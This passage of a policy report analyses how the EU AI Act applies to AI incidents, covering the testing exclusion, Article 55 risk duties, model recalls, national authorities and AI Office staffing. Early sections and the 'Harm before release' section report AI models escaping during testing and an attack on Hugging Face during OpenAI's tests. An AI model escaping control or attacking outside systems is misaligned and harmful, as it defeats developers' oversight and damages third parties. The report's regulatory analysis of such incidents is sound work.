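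According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations and could open them that month or in January. The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected EU-based organisations. A spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, there was no report that the Commission had opened proceedings or found that either company had broken the AI Act.

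### Does the Act cover incidents during testing?

Before the Commission can fine either company over the incidents, it will have to deal with Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a company places the system or model on the market or puts it into service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

Some lawyers think this puts the incidents beyond the Commission's reach, because they happened in tests before the models went on the EU market. Bot Mutiny reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service if it escapes during development. He thinks the law's drafters never foresaw the problem.

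An anonymous Commission official gave Euronews a different reading, saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. That incident affected customers in the EU, and the Commission compares it to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Virkkunen has also argued that the existing rules can deal with rogue systems, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026).

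The official's test is hard to find in Article 2(8). The exclusion ends when a company markets a model or puts it into service, and the article does not mention effects on the EU market. The sentence on real-world testing does not help the Commission much either. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape hardly fits that definition.

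Article 55 may give the Commission a better argument. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, the company would have breached Article 55 by managing risk poorly, and the escape would be evidence of that failure.

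The companies could reply that Article 55 does not apply to a particular model until they have put it on the market, and that Article 2(8) exempts everything they do with it before then. That defence would be strong for an unreleased model but much weaker for one already on sale in the EU. If the Commission fines either company, it can ask the Court of Justice to decide which reading is correct.

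## Do product-safety tools suit AI, and can the authorities use them?

A recall is one of the strongest measures an authority can order against an AI system already in use. Article 3(16) of the AI Act defines a recall as any measure that aims to have a system returned, taken out of service or disabled. The definition covers systems "made available to deployers", and people who use AI privately are not deployers. On a literal reading, disabling an app sold only to consumers would not be a recall. The gap probably matters little, since the authority could still restrict the app or order the provider to fix it.

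Article 3(17) defines a withdrawal as a measure to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. This definition and the Act's definition of a recall mention only systems. Article 93 nevertheless lets the Commission ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model, and the Act does not explain what either word means for models. The Commission would presumably apply the definitions by analogy, but a provider could dispute whether it must, for instance, disable copies that other companies run.

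### Recalling a model

The effect of an order would depend mainly on who holds copies of the model. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, it can cut off EU customers within hours. Withdrawal and recall then have almost the same effect, because new and existing customers lose access together. Some users could disguise their location, and the order must also cover any licensed copies that cloud companies host. The Dutch recruitment firm would lose its ranking feature overnight, and every other business that had built on the model would lose the features that rely on it. The Commission would have to weigh that damage against the risk. The developer would still have the model and could use it internally.

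The developer could instead replace the model with a corrected version. Customers of a hosted service would receive it automatically, whereas the owner of a recalled car has to take it to a garage. But developers change models often, and a repair that removes one dangerous ability may weaken other safeguards. Business customers also like to stay on older versions so that their own software keeps working. A useful order would therefore name the faulty versions and require the developer to retire them and run new tests on the replacement. The Commission's 2025 guidelines for model providers treat a provider's further development of its model as part of that model's lifecycle, so a new version number should not free the developer from its duties.

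Recall works worst for models with downloadable weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the files can run the model. The Commission could have the developer take the files down and warn users, and sharing platforms might delete their copies. Copies on other people's computers would still work, and the developer cannot reach them. Users may also have altered or renamed them. National authorities could still act against high-risk systems built from the weights, one system at a time. An order after publication would mostly come too late, and whether the Commission can act earlier depends on how Article 2(8) is read, which is unsettled.

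### A smartwatch recalled over its software

Authorities have already ordered a recall over a software fault. In early 2019 Iceland, which is outside the EU but takes part in Safety Gate, reported the Enox Safe-KID-One, a smartwatch that let parents locate and call a child. The watch's app exchanged unencrypted data with a server that did not check who sent requests. A stranger could read and change the location history and phone numbers, make the watch call a number they chose, or talk to the child wearing it. The authorities ordered a recall from users because the watch broke the EU's law on radio equipment.

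Product law allowed the watch to be recalled without proof that a child had come to harm. The recall was still a clumsy remedy, because the faults lay in the app and the server. Fixing them there might also have protected children whose parents never heard about the recall. The case was also easy to prove, since an inspector can demonstrate that a server lets strangers in and nobody would defend that as acceptable. A recruitment tool that ranks women slightly lower is harder to judge.

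### Can inspectors measure harm to rights?

*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), by the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, argues that the EU was applying a 1980s model of product regulation to questions of fundamental rights, with which standards bodies and product inspectors have little experience. Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit make a similar criticism in *The EU AI Act: Between the Rock of Product Safety and the Hard Place of Fundamental Rights* (2025). A laboratory can measure how hot a charger gets and compare the result with a limit, but no one has agreed a limit for how far a hiring tool may disadvantage women, and two reasonable measures of fairness can produce opposite results for the same tool.

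One argument for the product model is that physical safety also involves judgement. Engineers can estimate how many people a charger will burn, but someone has to decide how many burns are tolerable. Inspectors can also measure some discrimination, for example by testing a system with pairs of CVs that differ only in a trait such as sex.

The AI Act also involves bodies that know more about rights than product inspectors do. By June 2026 every member state had named the equality bodies and other rights authorities that can ask for documents and tests, according to a tracker by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks. From December 2027, certain deployers of Annex III systems must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using the system, and send the results to the market surveillance authority. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports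 that the Commission is collecting comments on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027. The assessments should catch problems that arise from where and how an organisation uses a system, which the provider's tests can miss. However, the organisation that wants to use the system writes the assessment itself.

Manipulation is harder to fit into this scheme. Soares quotes Lena-Maria Böswald, a policy researcher at the think tank Interface, who points out that AI can persuade people even when they know they are talking to a chatbot. An inspector can easily check that a chatbot tells users it is a machine, but a chatbot that passes this check could still steer their opinions. The authority would need quite different evidence to show that the chatbot broke the ban on harmful manipulation.

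### Systems that change and have many uses

A manufacturer traditionally tests a finished product for a stated purpose. An AI system may change with every update, and people use the same chatbot for recipes and for dismissal letters, so a test on the day of release may be a poor guide to the system a year later.

The EU had some experience regulating software that changes before the AI Act, because its medical device rules already covered diagnostic programs. The Act adds monitoring throughout a system's life and requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is roughly an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes to a learning system do not count if the provider planned and documented them in the first assessment. This lets a system improve without a new assessment each time, but an authority has to decide whether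 a given change was part of the plan.

Article 25 shifts responsibility when a system's purpose changes, so a company that turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool takes on the duties of a provider. This makes sense for a software firm that sells the result. It helps much less when an office manager pastes forty CVs into a chatbot and asks for a shortlist, because the manager has probably never heard of Article 25 and inspectors are unlikely to learn that the chatbot was used this way.

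The Act avoids the problem for general-purpose models by basing providers' duties on the model and its capabilities rather than a single intended purpose. Other laws cover part of the rest. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. It also summarises an analysis by Böswald, who treats that law as the main framework for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, including risks to elections and minors. She thinks the AI Act is still necessary because the Digital Services Act does not regulate how developers build and train models. She worries most that the Commission's two enforcement teams will work separately, and she recommends a shared risk matrix.

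### Providers that assess themselves

Most providers of Annex III systems carry out their own conformity assessment, though some biometric systems need an outside examiner. Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act: Beyond Motherhood and Apple Pie?*, criticise how much discretion this gives providers, who decide for themselves whether the remaining risks to people's rights are acceptable. Technical standards will guide that decision, but Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had already warned that private standards bodies would end up making political choices that the law left open.

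The Future Society and two other organisations, joined by researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, make similar complaints about the rules for the most capable models. In an open letter described in Uuk's November newsletter, they point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and evaluation results. Many large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed the voluntary code of practice for models. According to Soares, X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Companies that refuse to sign still have the same legal duties, but the AI Office has to examine whatever other method they use to comply.

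Certification by outside examiners can fail, just as self-assessment can. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with unapproved industrial silicone while a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. French inspectors uncovered the fraud when they visited the factory in 2010. Someone therefore has to be able to check products after they have been self-assessed or certified. If the Act does not allow the Commission or a national authority to rely on an examiner's assessment, they need their own staff who can test AI.

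### Harm before release

An AI model can harm outsiders before it is released, as the attack on Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests showed, whereas an unsold toaster is unlikely to hurt anyone outside the factory. According to a New York Times article summarised in Uuk's October newsletter, the Act's exclusion for testing makes it unclear how enforcement would apply to the attack.

Some of the Act's duties can apply before a model is on the market. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold for systemic risk, which may be well before anyone can buy access. National laws against hacking also apply whether or not a product is on sale, though prosecutors normally act only after an attack. Product law is still weakest before release, because most of its powers depend on a product reaching the market.

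### What the product-safety figures show

The authorities' ability to use these tools depends partly on money and staff. The best-known figures come from the Safety Gate alert system, which recorded 4,671 alerts in 2025, the most since it began in 2003, 13% more than in 2024 and over twice as many as in 2022 (European Commission, *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products*, 2026). The Commission takes the rise as a sign that the system is working better, while the trade publication DIY International quotes a comment calling the record "alarming" (*Safety Gate Report 2025*, 2026).

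The number of alerts can rise because there are more dangerous products or because authorities look harder for them. Where they look also seems to matter a lot. Almost eight in ten alerts about cosmetics, the largest category, concerned BMCHA, a banned synthetic fragrance. Those roughly 1,300 alerts made up more than a quarter of all alerts. Authorities know which ingredient to look for and can repeat the check on hundreds of perfumes, but they have no comparable test for an unfair ranking system.

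National authorities also reported 5,794 follow-up actions in 2025, up 35%. These include border stops, withdrawals, recalls and orders to remove online listings. Several countries may act on the same alert, so authorities may not have dealt with every product even though the total exceeds the number of alerts. The total also doesn't show how many consumers stopped using the goods.

Dangerous products can return to sale even after authorities have identified them. In 2025, the Commission's web crawler searched some 1.6 million sites and found over 20,800 products that Safety Gate already listed. An AI provider could presumably relaunch a banned app under another name just as easily, and a crawler that matches product listings would probably miss it.

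National authorities also test selected products together through the EU's Coordinated Activities on the Safety of Products. They are supposed to pick products that they suspect, so the failure rate is better evidence of how well they choose their targets than of how many goods in shops are unsafe. A failure rate of 50%, for example, would not mean that half the goods in shops are unsafe.

In March 2026 the European Commission promised the European Product Act, the successor to the 2019 rules, for later that year. Better rules on online sellers would help with imported perfumes and chargers, but would not by themselves give national authorities staff who can audit a language model.

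### Which countries have named AI authorities

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which appoints and monitors the outside examiners. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the national plans, found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. By 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted nine states that had named both authorities, twelve with only a proposal, an announcement or one of the two, and six with neither.

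The European Commission's official list, *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, named contact points for only eight countries in the spring of 2026, and three of those still awaited final adoption. Germany's parliament had not yet passed its draft law in June. The Netherlands had only published a draft, so the Dutch authority in the recruitment example will need new legislation before it can take on the case.

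Even the count of nine may be too high. It includes Denmark, where a 2025 law named the Agency for Digital Government and two other bodies. But the responsible ministry told B.T. in August 2026 that it was still working on designating supervisors, because a bill had lapsed with the March election. Perhaps the 2025 law covers only the first parts of the Act to take effect. The head of Denmark's Data Ethics Council objected that someone who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain, and an industry group objected that companies must follow rules that no authority can advise them on.

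Countries also organise the work differently. Cyprus made its Commissioner of Communications the market surveillance authority, notifying authority and contact point. Ireland named 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities and planned a national AI office to coordinate them. A company in Cyprus has one office to contact, and that office can gather its few AI specialists in one place. The Irish bodies know their own sectors much better, but each needs some AI expertise, and the 15 authorities may interpret the same rule differently.

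Most countries prefer a design like Ireland's. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) mapped 30 countries, including three outside the EU, and classed 67% as federated and 26.7% as centralised. The categories are rough. The paper classes the Netherlands as centralised, although the Future of Life Institute describes a Dutch draft with ten sectoral authorities. It also counts only 41 market surveillance authorities across all 30 countries, which seems low given that Ireland alone has 15, unless the count leaves out many sectoral bodies.

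The law firm CMS gives an estimate at the other extreme in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*. It relies on the Commission's lists of authorities that already supervise products, reasoning that each becomes an AI authority when its products contain AI. Its examples include Greece's recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. The 38 product categories include cosmetics, tobacco and textile labels, none of which appears in Annex I. The 2,000 figure therefore counts existing product regulators, many of which may never open an AI case.

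CMS is more convincing when it doubts that most such bodies could interpret an AI system's source code, which may be enormous and change continuously. An inspector would probably learn more about the recruitment tool by testing it with invented applicants than by reading its code.

### Staff at the AI Office

The AI Office has more specialists than most national authorities are likely to have, but it also supervises the largest developers. In late July 2026 a Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff in six teams, with 38 people in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower number for the unit that evaluates models. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen had earlier told a member of the European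 Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds. The differences are small and may come from staff turnover or from whom each source counts.

Another 38 staff may join, but according to Soares, the Commission had only proposed these posts, and they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, describes the additional staff as if they were about to start. They would be separate from the 38 people who already work on AI safety.

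Outside estimates of what the office needs are much higher. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 staff in the compliance and safety units. Those two units had 72 between them in July 2026. Transformer also compares the office's €46.5 million in funding with the £100 million Britain's AI Security Institute started with, and reports that at least two people had moved from Brussels to the institute.

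Headcounts don't include the outside help available to the office, which can appoint experts to test models, consult its scientific panel and draw on the EU's cybersecurity agency. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told Soares that the office should concentrate its enforcement staff, about 35 people by her count, on the few companies with the most capable models. That would make sense for addressing the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control. But the office also supervises many chatbots and the AI in the largest online platforms, and complaints about those will need staff too.
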